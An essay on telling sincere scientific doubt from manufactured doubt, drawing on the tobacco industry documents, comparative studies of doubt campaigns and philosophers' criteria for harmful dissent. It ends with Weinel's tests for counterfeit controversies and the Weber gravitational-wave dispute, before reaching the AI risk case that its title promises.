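# How to tell sincere scientific uncertainty from manufactured doubt, with AI risk as the test case

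## What manufactured doubt is and what the record shows

An interested party manufactures doubt when it deliberately creates or exaggerates uncertainty about a finding, usually to delay action. Tobacco companies are the standard example. For decades they told the public that nobody had proved cigarettes harmful, while making written plans to keep the question open. Sincere uncertainty is doubt based on the speaker's own reading of the evidence, whether or not that reading turns out to be right. Scientists regularly express it, in much the same words that others use to manufacture doubt.

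A regulator who hears that "the science is not settled" has to decide whether the doubt is sincere. If she believes manufactured doubt, a harmful product stays on sale while everyone waits for proof that its makers will never accept. If she mistakes sincere doubt for a campaign, she may regulate on the basis of an error and discredit the people who could have corrected it. Journalists face the same choice when they decide how much room to give a doubter, and citizens when they decide whom to believe. The problem has come up again with artificial intelligence, where some people argue that the dangers are too uncertain to regulate and others accuse AI companies of inflating them.

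The choice is hard because the sentence is nearly always true. The epidemiologist David Michaels explains why in *Doubt Is Their Product* (Scientific American, 2005). Researchers can't feed people toxic chemicals to see which dose causes cancer, so they study animals and people who have already been exposed, and both kinds of study leave gaps. A regulator who had to wait for certainty would never act. Michaels reserves the term "manufactured uncertainty" for the doubt that companies add to those gaps. For example, a firm accused of exposing its workers to a dangerous chemical hires researchers to cast doubt on the studies, or a drug maker publicises the trials that went well and ignores or hides the others.

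### The tobacco record

By the early 1950s researchers had strong evidence that cigarettes were killing tens of thousands of people a year. The manufacturers responded with a multimillion-dollar publicity campaign whose central claim was that the hazard remained unproven. In 1954 the six major US companies also set up a committee to fund research. The committee gave well-paid work to scientists willing to cast doubt on the evidence, according to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Blowing Smoke*.

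According to the historian of science Robert Proctor (2008), in *Agnotology*, the tobacco companies dismissed epidemiology (the study of disease across populations) as mere statistics and autopsy findings as anecdotes. They called for laboratory proof, knowing it was hard to get because small animals do not contract cancer from breathing smoke, and rats do not live for the twenty or thirty years that the disease takes to develop in people. When experimenters produced tumours by painting tobacco tar on the shaved backs of mice, the companies admitted only that smoke contained "mouse carcinogens". In court, their lawyers later argued both that everyone had always known smoking was dangerous, so smokers were to blame, and that nobody had ever proved it, so the companies had had nothing to warn about.

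The most famous piece of evidence is a nine-page internal proposal that staff at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote in 1969. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* reproduces the key passage. "Doubt is our product," the writer explained, because doubt was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind and a means of establishing a controversy. The proposal doesn't name its author, but SourceWatch guesses from a memo ordering the work that it was a brand marketing supervisor. The plan was to print text about smoking and health inside the company's cigarette advertisements. The company later developed such advertisements for its KOOL brand and tested them on focus groups.

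Despite its fame, the proposal alone does not show that Brown & Williamson knew smoking was dangerous. Its writer expected a controversy to create an opening for "the real facts about smoking and health", and a neighbouring document lists as its first objective the removal of a "false conviction" that smoking causes lung cancer. Either somebody at the company believed the conviction was false or the staff kept up the pretence among themselves. The proposal does show that the marketers wanted a public controversy because it would help sales. *The Cigarette Papers*, a 1996 book by Stanton Glantz and colleagues, is a better source for what the company knew. In May 1994 an anonymous sender who signed as "Mr. Butts" had sent Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, 4,000 pages of internal documents. They cover more than thirty years and show that the company had long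 understood the dangers.

Fred Panzer, a vice president of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobby group, described the strategy more exactly in a 1972 memo. He wrote that for nearly twenty years the industry had defended itself in the courts, in politics and in public opinion by "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it", as quoted in SourceWatch's *Roper Proposal*. A campaign that avoids denial need not contain a single false statement, so outsiders can't rely on finding one to detect it.

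These papers are public because of leaks and lawsuits. A 1998 settlement forced the companies to release documents in bulk, and the UCSF Industry Documents Library now holds 14 million of them. In 2006 the US federal judge Gladys Kessler drew on documents like these when she ruled in the government's fraud case against the companies. She concluded that from at least 1953 until at least 2000 every defendant had falsely denied that smoking harms health, and that they had coordinated a campaign to distort the evidence.

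Proctor wanted a name for the study of such things, and in 1992 the linguist Iain Boal made one up for him from Greek roots for "not" and "know". Agnotology is the study of how ignorance is produced and kept up. In the book that Proctor and Schiebinger edited, Proctor separates ignorance that nobody has yet got round to removing, ignorance that follows from choosing to study one thing and so neglecting another, and ignorance that somebody engineers as a strategy. He admits that deliberate and inadvertent neglect can be hard to tell apart. The same volume has a chapter by Michaels on industry's use of uncertainty and one by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who carried the approach over to global warming. As *Agnotological Challenges* summarises their work, they diagnosed a systematic effort from right-wing political circles to hide the human causes of climate change. That widened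 the suspect's profile, since a cigarette company protects its sales, while a political network may be protecting an idea. (Internal papers from oil companies have since raised the commercial question about climate science too.)

### Five campaigns compared

Histories like these each show how one campaign worked. Rebecca Goldberg and Laura Vandenberg, who work on environmental health, wanted to know what several campaigns had in common, a comparison that to their knowledge nobody had made. They had already reviewed five cases in *Distract, delay, disrupt* (2019): the tobacco industry; the coal industry, which fought miners' claims for black lung disease; the sugar industry, which shifted the blame for heart disease onto dietary fat; Syngenta, which makes the weedkiller atrazine and attacked a scientist who had found that it disrupts the hormones of aquatic animals; and the Marshall Institute,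 a conservative think tank of Cold War physicists who played down the effect of fossil fuels on the climate. They chose cases that others had documented well and avoided companies with lawsuits in progress.

Goldberg and Vandenberg (2021), in *The science of spin*, define manufactured doubt as the "deliberate alteration and misrepresentation of knowable facts and empirical evidence" to serve an agenda, often a financial one. They began with tobacco documents, added books, journal articles and investigative journalism, and listed every deceptive tactic they found. They did the same for four other cases, adding new tactics and broadening existing definitions where a practice differed slightly. The final list had 28 tactics.

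Five of the 28 turned up in every case:

- attacking the design of unwelcome studies;
- recruiting reputable people as supporters;
- misrepresenting data, for instance by picking out the favourable results;
- using exaggerated or absolute language, such as "junk science";
- gaining improper influence over government and law.

Goldberg and Vandenberg regard these five as the most effective tactics and, together, as the strongest indication that doubt is manufactured. Their evidence does not fully support this, because they studied only campaigns they already took to be manufactured and so could not say how often honest scientists and advocates use the same tactics. The list also leans towards tobacco, where it started. Their table shows tobacco companies using 25 of the 28 tactics and the coal industry only 10, and some of that gap must come from the order in which they looked and the number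 of documents available. They concede most of these limits, noting that they had no established criteria for what counts as a tactic, did not search the literature systematically, and often had to infer intent from another author's wording. They also record personal attacks on opponents for Syngenta and the Marshall Institute but not for tobacco, although Brown & Williamson, in its 1969 objectives, dismissed the case against cigarettes as the work of "publicity-seeking opportunists".

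The first tactic on their list, criticising study design, is also the most awkward to treat as a sign of manufactured doubt, because scientists do it as part of their job. Goldberg and Vandenberg count only criticism that dwells on flaws with minimal effect on the result, but whether a flaw has a minimal effect is itself a scientific question, and often the one in dispute. For example, Zenone, Silva and colleagues (2021), in *How does the British Soft Drink Association respond to media research reporting*, write that the soft drink industry works in public to undermine the evidence that its products do harm. A conscientious referee might also find fault with some of that evidence, since diet studies do have trouble showing causation. It would look odd, though, if a referee found the same fault in nearly every study that threatened one product.

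Goldberg and Vandenberg therefore tell readers to weigh tactics rather than count them. Health advocates also exaggerate and hold one-sided conferences, and anybody can commit a logical fallacy. Suppressing a damaging result weighs far more, but it is also the hardest tactic to see. *The Science for Profit Model*, a separate classification of corporate influence on science, gives the example of lawyers who advised British American Tobacco not to do research in Canada, Germany and Brazil because the findings might help people suing the company. No outsider could have noticed research that never took place. Goldberg and Vandenberg say that court-ordered disclosure was essential to all five of their cases and that a new case would be hard to prove without it.

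Most people who have to judge a live dispute have no such documents. They must rely on signs, which are observable features of an actor's conduct that make manufactured doubt more or less likely. The actor is the person, company or group being judged. The 28 tactics are candidate signs. Some are probably good signs, but others, like criticism of study design, are poor ones until somebody has checked the criticism.

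### What the messages do to readers

Internal documents reveal what a company hoped to achieve. Whether its messages work on readers is a separate question, which Maani, van Schalkwyk and colleagues (2021) tested directly in *Manufacturing doubt*. They studied "alternative causation" arguments, in which a company answers a question about one cause by listing others. In a typical example from 1992, British American Tobacco said that cancer is a complex disease, that many things besides smoking are linked to it, including diet, viruses, heredity and stress, and that only further research would fill the gaps.

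Little in that argument can be refuted item by item, but it lacks proportion. *Nothing can be done until everything is done*, a study of such arguments in the food, drink, alcohol and gambling industries, points out that lung cancer has many causes, but smoking is still the most important.

Maani and colleagues ran five randomised trials with members of an online survey panel. The topics were smoking and lung cancer, alcohol and breast cancer, alcohol and foetal alcohol syndrome, sugary drinks and obesity, and fossil fuels and climate change. In each trial, they randomly assigned participants to read a statement from either an industry-sponsored organisation or an independent source such as the British health service, with the source's name removed. Participants then reported how certain they were about the risk. Across the trials, 3,284 people read industry messages and 3,297 read independent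 ones.

Pooled over the five trials, the odds of coming away uncertain or mistaken were 1.60 times as high after an industry message as after an independent one (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 1.99). If 20 in 100 readers of the independent text came away uncertain or mistaken, that ratio would mean about 29 in 100 did after the industry text. The effect was largest among people who knew little about the subject, with an odds ratio of 2.24, against 1.85 for the moderately knowledgeable and 1.28 for those who rated themselves very knowledgeable. By topic, the effects were largest for breast cancer and climate change.

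That is good evidence that the messages work, but weaker evidence about manufactured doubt, because the wordings that Maani and colleagues used differ in bluntness as well as in origin. One independent text on breast cancer is eight words long and likens alcohol to tobacco. One industry text goes through family history, hormone treatment and age at menarche, and names alcohol as a cause only in its last sentence. A careful epidemiologist's honest summary, with all its caveats, might also leave readers less sure, but no group in the trials read one. Maani and colleagues word their conclusion with some care, describing messages that "appear intended" to play down risk.

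The blog Velvet Glove, Iron Fist attacked the paper in *Behold the merchants of doubt!* (2022), complaining that public health campaigners now treat every industry they dislike as if it were the tobacco industry. The complaint would be hopeless as an account of the tobacco documents, but it has some merit as a warning about the label "merchant of doubt", which is convenient to use against opponents. The trials cannot show whether the alcohol charities or soft drink companies behind the texts meant to mislead.

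A shift in certainty does not necessarily lead to a shift in behaviour. *The Psychological Impacts and Message Features of Health Misinformation*, a review of 64 randomised trials, found that in 49% of cases misinformation damaged the attitudes and beliefs that precede behaviour. *Understanding and Addressing Misinformation About Science* (2025), a report from the National Academies, the US body that advises government on science, finds limited evidence that misinformation directly changes what individuals do. It finds more potential for harm where a well-resourced campaign spreads the message, and every campaign in Goldberg and Vandenberg's comparison had financial backing.

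### Four kinds of doubt

A doubter can be sincere and right. In 2020, a doctor might have questioned whether hydroxychloroquine would help Covid patients even though it was loudly promoted, and research later found it ineffective.

A doubter can also be sincere and wrong. For decades many geologists, reasoning from the evidence they had, rejected continental drift. Magnetic stripes on the sea floor, which became important evidence for it, had turned up during the Second World War, but the military kept them secret until the 1950s because they helped it hunt submarines. Proctor thinks the theory could otherwise have won acceptance years earlier.

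Other doubters don't notice that their interests or loyalties bias their reading of the evidence. Goldberg and Vandenberg mention regulators who favor the industry they oversee and expect to work for it one day. They also describe people who pass on doubt that others manufactured. The Marshall Institute gave the US government a report that blamed the sun for global warming and left out the data that pointed to other causes, and cabinet members praised it. Nothing suggests that the cabinet members knew what was missing.

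Manufactured doubt is the fourth case, and intent separates it from bias. Neither error nor dissent is enough to identify it. Honest people are often wrong, and a manufactured doubt could turn out to be correct by luck. A dissenter, meaning someone who disagrees with a claim that most relevant experts accept, may belong to any of the four kinds, though philosophers have proposed criteria for harmful dissent. Falsehood is too narrow a test because it would miss Panzer's formula of doubt without denial, as would the National Academies' definition of disinformation about science, which requires the speaker to know that the information is false. The National Academies add that what counts as misinformation can change as evidence accumulates, so it is fair to judge a doubter only by the evidence available at the time.

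One campaign can involve several of these people at once. In the 1980s and 1990s, Philip Morris paid historians through its Project Cosmic programme for work that would present drug use in a moderate light. Proctor puts the payments at hundreds of thousands of dollars. A historian who took the money may have believed every word he wrote, so judging Philip Morris insincere does not settle whether he was.

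## Choosing what to judge

Manufactured doubt differs from other kinds in its intent, but motive is hard to judge from a text. When Philip Morris paid historians, the company and the writer may have had different motives for the same page, and a reader has only the page. A regulator could instead judge conduct, meaning what an actor publishes, pays for, repeats and leaves out. Or she could judge the standards of evidence an actor applies, such as how much proof a company wants before it accepts that its product does harm. She has to choose first, because the choice determines which facts she looks for.

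Philosophers of science have argued about this choice for more than a decade, but they ask a slightly different question. They want to know which dissent holds science back, whether or not anyone meant it to. Calling doubt manufactured also makes a claim about its purpose.

### Motive

In *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt* (2015), the philosophers Biddle and Leuschner start from an offer by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. According to them, it promised $10,000 to scientists who provided results contradicting the fourth report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Most people would call that an attempt to buy a conclusion. Biddle and Leuschner agree that something is wrong with the offer, but they found it surprisingly hard to say what.

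Wanting a particular result can't be the fault, because scientists usually want one. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn held that researchers who accept a theory know roughly how most experiments should come out, and suspect their own work first when a result differs. A political or financial interest can't be the whole fault either. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that a community of scientists who want fame or money as well as truth can do better than one that wants only truth, because ambition leads people to try different approaches. That leaves people who care about politics or money and not at all about truth. Biddle and Leuschner think that doubt from such people probably does hold science back. They still reject motive as the test, partly because some climate sceptics believe what they say, and partly because it is extremely hard to show that a scientist's aims are wholly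 or even mainly political.

De Melo-Martín, who wrote *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018) with Kristen Intemann, a book that much of the later debate responds to, goes further in *On the Harms of Agnotological Practices and How to Address Them* (2023). She argues that motive does not determine the quality of research, because somebody who intends to confuse the public can still pay for a sound study. In the 1960s and 1970s, for example, the sugar industry funded research that blamed fat and cholesterol for heart disease. The results on fat were arguably sound, but the programme drew attention away from sugar. (She acknowledges that other scholars have challenged this history.) When a company does produce unsound research, the unsoundness is the problem, and a critic can point to it without knowing why anybody did the work.

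Motives are also hard to find out. People with bad ones hide them, and a large study can have dozens of contributors, followed by lobbyists and politicians who use the results for their own purposes. Some philosophers have therefore looked for outward signs of bad faith, such as a financial interest, a habit of addressing the public rather than other scientists, or criticism that never offers an alternative. De Melo-Martín finds an innocent explanation for each. A rule that excluded everyone with a financial stake would also exclude two people in examples that Furman passes on in *The Fight against Doubt*, a review of the book of the same name: Paul Offit, a leading defender of vaccine safety who has investments in the vaccine industry, and Rajendra Pachauri, a former chair of the IPCC who has investments in alternative energy.

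Her objection about timing is the most damaging. Hardly anybody now disputes the tobacco companies' motives, because the documents are public. But the companies set up their research committee in 1954, and Glantz didn't receive the papers from "Mr. Butts" until 1994. A test that needed those papers would have taken forty years to give a result, while smokers were dying.

Motive still matters. De Melo-Martín accepts that it is relevant to blame, and she says the discovery of bad motives limited the companies' continuing influence and won some redress. But a regulator in the middle of a dispute can't start from motive, because she has to infer it from something she can observe.

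### Standards of evidence

Biddle and Leuschner considered the consequences of the doubter being wrong instead of the doubter's motive. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner made the classic argument about inductive risk, which is the harm that follows from wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim. Nobody can verify a claim completely, so a scientist has to decide how much evidence is enough, and that should depend on how bad a mistake would be. Scientists should want stronger evidence to accept that a drug has no serious side effects than to accept that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

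If Rudner is right, a company could reply that it only weighs the possible mistakes differently from its critics. Biddle and Leuschner answer with the philosopher Torsten Wilholt's example of bisphenol A, an industrial chemical that resembles oestrogen. Among low-dose studies, 90% of those funded by government found an association with harm, and none of those funded by industry did. Some of the industry studies used a strain of rat that is unusually insensitive to oestrogen, which made harm much harder to detect. An expert group convened by the US National Toxicology Program has set out the standard in toxicology, which is that researchers should choose animals that respond to the kind of substance they are testing, not animals that are convenient or familiar. Wilholt argues that every scientist has to trade one kind of mistake against another, but that researchers who break a shared standard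 to get the result they prefer are biased.

From this Biddle and Leuschner built four conditions. Dissent from a hypothesis obstructs knowledge, they propose, if all four hold:

1. Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences outside science.
2. The dissenting research violates established standards.
3. The dissenting research guards against producer risks by accepting greater public risks.
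4. For the most part, one group bears the first kind of risk and another group bears the second.

A producer risk is the risk of wrongly accepting that a product does harm, which costs its maker money. A public risk is the risk of wrongly rejecting that claim, which harms the public. Any case that meets all four conditions counts as harmful, but a case that meets only three might still be harmful for some other reason.

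In *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?*, the philosopher Boaz Miller argues that the long denial that smoking causes lung cancer meets all four conditions. Wrongly rejecting that hypothesis meant illness and death for smokers and the people close to them. The contrarian research relied on dubious standards. It protected the tobacco companies from losing sales over a false alarm, but left the public exposed if smoking did cause cancer. Most of the resulting disease fell on the public, while the companies kept the profits.

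The tobacco campaign is easy to judge in hindsight, but in 1954 the condition about standards would have been difficult to apply. The companies' demand for laboratory proof seemed rigorous to anyone who didn't know how hard such proof was to get. The condition also covers only research, and much of the campaign was advertising.

Biddle and Leuschner use a comparison to explain how unequal risks can obstruct knowledge as well as hurt people. If somebody published bad research against Einstein's claim that simultaneity is relative, physicists could ignore it, since no powerful company or politician has a financial stake in the answer. Climate scientists have had a different experience. In 1998 Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes published what became known as the hockey stick graph, which shows northern temperatures rising sharply in the twentieth century. Stephen McIntyre and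 Ross McKitrick, neither of them a climate scientist, first blamed the shape on bad data and then on a statistical convention. In 2005 a US congressman demanded Mann's funding sources, computer code and research history, and he later called hearings. A report from the US National Academy of Sciences vindicated the graph, with high confidence for the past 400 years and less for earlier centuries.

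Biddle and Leuschner argue that science was harmed both by the time Mann lost and by the caution of colleagues who feared similar treatment. The lost time is well documented, although they rely heavily on Mann's own book. The caution is harder to establish. They cite remarks by a few scientists and a tendency of IPCC reports to underestimate emissions and sea-level rise, but that tendency might reflect scientists' ordinary dislike of false alarms. They concede that the question needs more research.

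Le Bihan and Amadi (2017), in *On Epistemically Detrimental Dissent*, think this account puts too much weight on agendas and consequences. They distinguish factors that make the difference in a wide range of circumstances from factors that contribute only when conditions are right. Political or financial agendas and severe consequences are contributing factors, neither necessary nor sufficient for dissent to obstruct science. On their view, the difference is made when somebody produces skewed science and somebody spreads it effectively to the public. Amadi (2017), in *Epistemically Detrimental Dissent in Climate Science*, a master's thesis that Le Bihan supervised, gives as the reason that values and interests are inescapable in any science that bears on policy, so a judge who finds them in a dispute cannot tell from them which side is obstructing the science.

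The revision suits a regulator because she has some chance of seeing both things happen. A skewed paper that nobody promotes does little damage, which fits the Einstein comparison. Deciding what counts as skewed is harder. If each of the sugar industry's studies on fat was sound, only the choice of subject was skewed, and no referee checking one paper at a time would have noticed.

### Doubt that costs producers money

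De Melo-Martín and Intemann's best counterexamples are the denial that HIV causes AIDS and the claim that childhood vaccines are unsafe. Both threaten drug companies, which sell the treatments and vaccines, so neither fits a condition about sparing producers at the public's expense. Even climate scepticism fits imperfectly, because it helps fossil fuel companies but hurts companies that sell alternative energy. Miller points out that these cases don't strictly refute Biddle and Leuschner, who claimed only to have given sufficient conditions. Their test still isn't much use if it misses HIV denial.

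De Melo-Martín and Intemann also doubt that anybody can apply the condition about standards during a dispute, because the two sides often disagree about whether somebody has broken a rule. Data that one group treats as noise may be a signal to the other. Biddle and Leuschner say that McIntyre and McKitrick, in the hockey stick dispute, threw out a real warming pattern as noise, while McIntyre and McKitrick said that the pattern was an artefact of the method. A later reanalysis supported Biddle and Leuschner, but a congressman reading the first exchange of papers would not have had it.

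Miller tries to keep the idea of inductive risk and repair the conditions. On his account dissent is inappropriate if any one of these is true:

- the process that generated it, or that turned it into a basis for policy, was politically illegitimate, for instance because of massive lobbying;
- accepting it would distribute the risks of error unjustly;
- it uses a threshold of evidence so loose or strict that researchers can't learn anything, or one that its users know is likely to rule out certain results.

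It no longer matters whether a producer gains or loses, so HIV denial qualifies.

The condition about thresholds is the most precise. Scientists commonly accept a result only if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. Miller regards 5% as a convention that could as well have been 4.6% or 6%, and he thinks 7% might sometimes be better for deciding whether a substance is harmful. At 45%, a "significant" result would mean hardly anything. His example of a threshold that rules out a result is a study of ladybugs. In 2001 a researcher who worked for industry tested corn engineered to contain a toxin against root worms. After eight days, almost all the ladybugs that ate the corn had died. In a later experiment, the researcher stopped recording after seven days and concluded that the corn was safe for ladybugs.

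The other conditions are harder to use. Miller leaves it to ethicists and ordinary politics to say which processes are legitimate and which distributions of risk are just, and people on opposite sides of a fight over regulation rarely agree on either. The condition about unjust risk can also depend on the facts in dispute. HIV deniers say that the drugs cause the symptoms, so in their view it is treatment that exposes patients to unfair risk. Miller's solution is to adopt whichever view is more likely to rest on knowledge. He argues that a consensus probably does if its members mean the same things by their terms, draw on several kinds of evidence and come from varied backgrounds. He attributes the HIV dissent to outside political support and to the personal investment of a few scientists, chiefly the molecular biologist Peter Duesberg, in their own theory, but says he has no room to present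 the evidence. He also has to explain why the dissenters dissent, so he is considering motive again and faces the difficulties de Melo-Martín raises.

In *Inductive risk and epistemically detrimental dissent in policy-relevant science*, Paetkau (2024) proposes keeping Biddle and Leuschner's four conditions but dropping the requirement that all of them hold. A judge would instead rate how far a dissent meets each condition and weigh the ratings together. HIV denial would score high for its consequences and its breaches of standards, and the fact that it costs drug companies money would no longer exempt it. Paetkau adds that such a judgement can reflect changes in a dissent's scientific standing, so an objection that was reasonable when the evidence was thin could become obstructive later. But somebody has to decide how much each condition counts, and a person who already distrusts the dissenter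 will be tempted to choose weights that give the expected answer.

### Using a criterion in time

De Melo-Martín says a criterion for identifying manufactured doubt must be reliable, so that nobody mistakes honest research for a ploy, and must work early enough to prevent the harm. How reliable it has to be depends on how people use it. If scientists use it only to pick out papers for closer checking, a mistake does little harm, because checking papers is already their job. If they use it to decide whom to ignore, they may miss a good idea, most likely from somebody outside the mainstream who questions its assumptions. Mistakenly banning research would be worse still, and any ban would be hard to enforce because the research in question often has private funding.

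She doubts that even a perfect criterion would help much, because exposing bad research publicises it and takes up scientists' time, while ignoring it leaves it unanswered. As evidence, she points out that scientists have spent years exposing the flaws in climate scepticism, yet only about 57% of US adults believe that human activity is the main cause of climate change. This is weak evidence against answering the sceptics, because nobody knows what the figure would be if scientists had kept quiet. De Melo-Martín and Intemann had already called the targeting of dissent "misguided and dangerous" in *Who's Afraid of Dissent?* (2014).

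Their alternative is to build warranted trust in scientific institutions, on the theory that a public with good reason to trust scientists can tolerate a lot of bad dissent. Furman retells their main example. Thabo Mbeki, then president of South Africa, suspected mainstream AIDS researchers of at least implicit racism, so he gathered his own evidence and consulted fringe scientists. This led to 330,000 avoidable deaths. Furman argues that the fringe would not have mattered if Mbeki had trusted mainstream researchers.

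De Melo-Martín also suspects that people often resist a policy because of their values, not because somebody misled them about the facts. She notes that 77% of people in Germany consider climate change a global emergency, but only 44% fully agree that each person is responsible for behaving in a climate-friendly way. A German who wants the government to deal with climate change could call it an emergency without fully agreeing about personal responsibility, so the survey is poor evidence about support for policy. Her general point still holds, since somebody can accept all the science on smoking and oppose a tobacco tax.

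Trust is a sensible aim, but somebody still has to decide which scientists deserve it. Companies that manufacture doubt recruit reputable people because the public trusts them. Respected institutions can be wrong too, as de Melo-Martín's own account of the opioid crisis shows. In the 1990s the American Pain Society proposed that doctors treat pain as a "fifth vital sign", and other respected bodies supported the campaign. Meanwhile, drug manufacturers promoted opioids for long-term use, played down the risk of addiction and influenced clinical guidelines. A patient who trusted the institutions would have accepted bad advice. De Melo-Martín would reply that the trust has to be warranted, but somebody has to examine what the institutions do to find out whether it is.

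Elliott, a philosopher at Michigan State University, points out in *Navigating Dissent by Managing Value Judgments* that trust also takes years to build, but journalists and policymakers have to decide now how to respond to a dissenter. He grants that criteria like Miller's work for flagrant cases. They are less help in hard cases, where people disagree about whether a dissenter has met the conditions. For those, he proposes bringing the disputed value judgements into the open and managing them.

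One of his hard cases is bisphenol A, which Biddle and Leuschner used to illustrate plain bias. Some commentators attribute doubts about its harmfulness to the chemical industry's influence, while others think those doubts deserve a hearing. Another is whether long courses of antibiotics help people who still have symptoms after Lyme disease treatment. Prominent experts have called the dissenting view that they do "antiscientific", yet some trials found that patients had less fatigue for a time.

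### Signs as evidence

Most of these objections are to a definition of manufactured doubt, which a single counterexample can refute, and the critics have found several. A sign of manufactured doubt only has to be more common among actors who manufacture doubt than among sincere ones, so it can be useful despite counterexamples. Offit's investments can count slightly against him without settling the question, and the strength of the evidence for vaccine safety can easily outweigh them. It also matters little that HIV denial hurts drug companies, because denial that lacks one sign of manufactured doubt may still show others.

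Treating signs as evidence gives the regulator a probability, which is good enough for deciding whose claims to check more closely but a poor basis for silencing anybody. Before she can combine the signs, she also needs to know how often each one misleads, and she can't learn that from the philosophers' examples or from Goldberg and Vandenberg's five campaigns.

Conduct gives an observer more to judge than motive or research standards do. She can see much of it while the dispute is still going on, which answers de Melo-Martín's objection about timing. She can judge a company's conduct as she would a person's, without deciding whose motives within the company count. Conduct also includes advertising, lobbying and the choice of research topics, which a test of research standards leaves out.

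A reader doesn't have to know whether 5% or 7% is the right threshold to check whether an actor uses the same one for studies that help it and studies that hurt it. Suppose a company dismissed tumours in mice as irrelevant to people, then defended itself by citing a mouse study that found no tumours. That would be grounds for suspicion, whatever mice can show about human cancer.

Some conduct is also good evidence of motive. The rat studies and the ladybug study both made harm hard to detect, but the ladybug study is more suspicious. A laboratory might use an insensitive strain of rat because it has always used that strain, which is presumably why the toxicologists warned against choosing a strain out of familiarity. The ladybug researcher had already seen what happened by the eighth day, so ignorance can't explain stopping at the seventh, though there could be an innocent reason, such as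 a fixed protocol.

An outsider could see this only by comparing the two experiments. If the company had kept the first one private, the second would have looked like an ordinary week-long safety test. Exposed misconduct is therefore better evidence of manufactured doubt than a clean public record is of sincerity, especially when the actor controls the record.

Judging conduct is also fairer to the person being judged. A researcher accused of lying can do little except deny it, but a researcher asked why the recording stopped after seven days can give a reason that other people can check.

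## Establishing how unsettled the science is

A regulator has to find out how much the relevant experts know before she looks at who is speaking, because a doubt is exaggerated only if it goes beyond the real uncertainty. "The science is not settled" was a fair thing to say about continental drift in 1930 but a misleading thing to say about smoking in 1972. Working in this order also helps keep her suspicions from biasing her judgment. Once she hears that a chemical company paid for a study, she will probably notice its flaws sooner than those of a university study, and she may never learn that the university's scientists share the company's doubts.

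Public opinion is a poor guide to what experts think. De Melo-Martín reports that 23% of US adults believe scientists disagree a lot about whether climate change is happening, although scientists overwhelmingly agree that it is. In *Counterfeit Scientific Controversies in Science Policy Contexts*, Weinel (2008) advises policymakers to ask first whether the disagreement they see in public matches the uncertainty among experts. If it does, they must be careful how they use the science. If somebody created the controversy for other purposes, he thinks they should ignore it.

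### Facts, forecasts and values

A contested statement usually contains several claims, and only some of them are scientific. Elliott's main example is the treatment of Lyme disease, a bacterial infection spread by ticks. Medical guidelines call for 10 to 28 days of antibiotics and advise against long courses for patients who still feel ill afterwards. Some doctors and patients disagree, saying that perhaps 10 to 20% of treated patients have lasting symptoms, that the infection may persist, and that long courses sometimes help.

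The sentence "long courses of antibiotics don't work" combines a claim of fact, a forecast and a value judgement. The claim of fact is that, on the usual reading of the trials, patients got no benefit apart from temporary relief from fatigue in some of them. The forecast is about patients unlike those in the trials. The researchers tested a single antibiotic, and some of their patients had already taken a lot of antibiotics, whereas dissenting doctors often prescribe combinations of drugs. The value judgement is about whether a small chance of relief justifies the risk of serious side effects, and whether insurers should pay for the treatment.

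A desperate patient and an insurer could agree about every trial and still disagree about the treatment. Mistaking that disagreement for doubt about the science can mislead people. The insurer can present a decision about cost as a finding that the evidence is unclear, and an expert can call the patient unscientific for accepting a risk that the expert would refuse.

The separation is never complete, because scientists also make value judgements when they weigh evidence. Elliott defines a value judgement as a choice that involves weighing desirable features instead of following fixed rules. In the Lyme dispute, experts have to decide how much weight to give reports of individual patients who improved dramatically, when the randomised trials mostly point the other way. Critics also say that some trials had too few patients to detect a benefit, and deciding how many are enough is partly a judgement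 too. A regulator can't remove these choices, but she can ask each expert to state them, for example "I give individual reports no weight", so that other people can challenge them.

Elliott also distinguishes believing a claim from acting on it and from thinking it worth investigating. A doctor could doubt that long courses work and still want a trial of drug combinations. This distinction is useful when a company calls for more research. Nearly any question deserves more research, so the need for it doesn't show that people know too little to act.

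### Kiwi fruit and lung cancer

Weinel imagines waking up one morning believing that eating kiwi fruit causes lung cancer, perhaps because people inhale fibres from the skin. He sends out a press release. Newspapers run the story, heavy kiwi eaters with lung cancer come forward, and worried citizens campaign for a ban. Cancer specialists object, but the row continues. If the government took such a row seriously, he argues, anybody could start a scientific controversy and make the public pay to investigate it.

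The story fails in four ways, which he turns into four tests:

1. **Continuity with science.** The person making the claim should be trying to fit it to existing science, changing only what new findings require. Revolutionary ideas can pass. A book chapter that South Africa's health minister circulated in 2000 could not, since its author blamed HIV on the Illuminati, aliens and the CIA.
2. **Expertise.** The person who started the controversy should have learned the subject among specialists or through long practice. Formal qualifications aren't necessary. Somebody who had known many kiwi workers and seen them die of lung cancer would be worth hearing.
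3. **Research.** Somebody should have done systematic work that supports the claim, though not necessarily in a peer-reviewed journal.
4. **Live argument.** The relevant experts should still be arguing about the claim. If they have rejected it and no longer bother to answer, the argument is over until new evidence reopens it.

Weinel makes the strong claim that a controversy is "counterfeit" if it fails even one test. But he concludes only that politicians shouldn't cite such a controversy as a reason to act or to delay. Kiwi fruit might really cause cancer, for example, and scientists would be free to look into it.

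### A dispute that was already over

The physicist Joseph Weber pioneered the search for gravitational waves, which are ripples in space and time. In the 1960s he invented the room-temperature bar detector to find them. By the early 1990s his colleagues wanted the US Congress to fund LIGO, a laser observatory that would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Weber lobbied against it, telling members of Congress that his bars were just as sensitive.

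In 1984 Weber presented new calculations of the sensitivity of his gravitational-wave detectors, which were metal bars. When astronomers observed a supernova in 1987, the only two detectors running were room-temperature bars, one in Weber's laboratory in Maryland and one in Italy. The two groups found 12 coincidences in their records. The leading journal *Physical Review* rejected their paper, but an Italian journal published it in 1989. Weber's opponents could cite a refutation that Leonid Grischuk published in 1992. A congressional aide who looked up these papers would have seen a respectable scientific dispute.

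Physicists had finished arguing about Weber's bars in the 1980s, and almost everyone in the field thought he was wrong. They had raised their objections at conferences but hadn't bothered to publish them, because nothing depended on the answer until Weber went to Congress. Weinel takes this history from the sociologist Harry Collins, who calls Grischuk's paper a "political marker", meaning a paper useful mainly because people can point to it.

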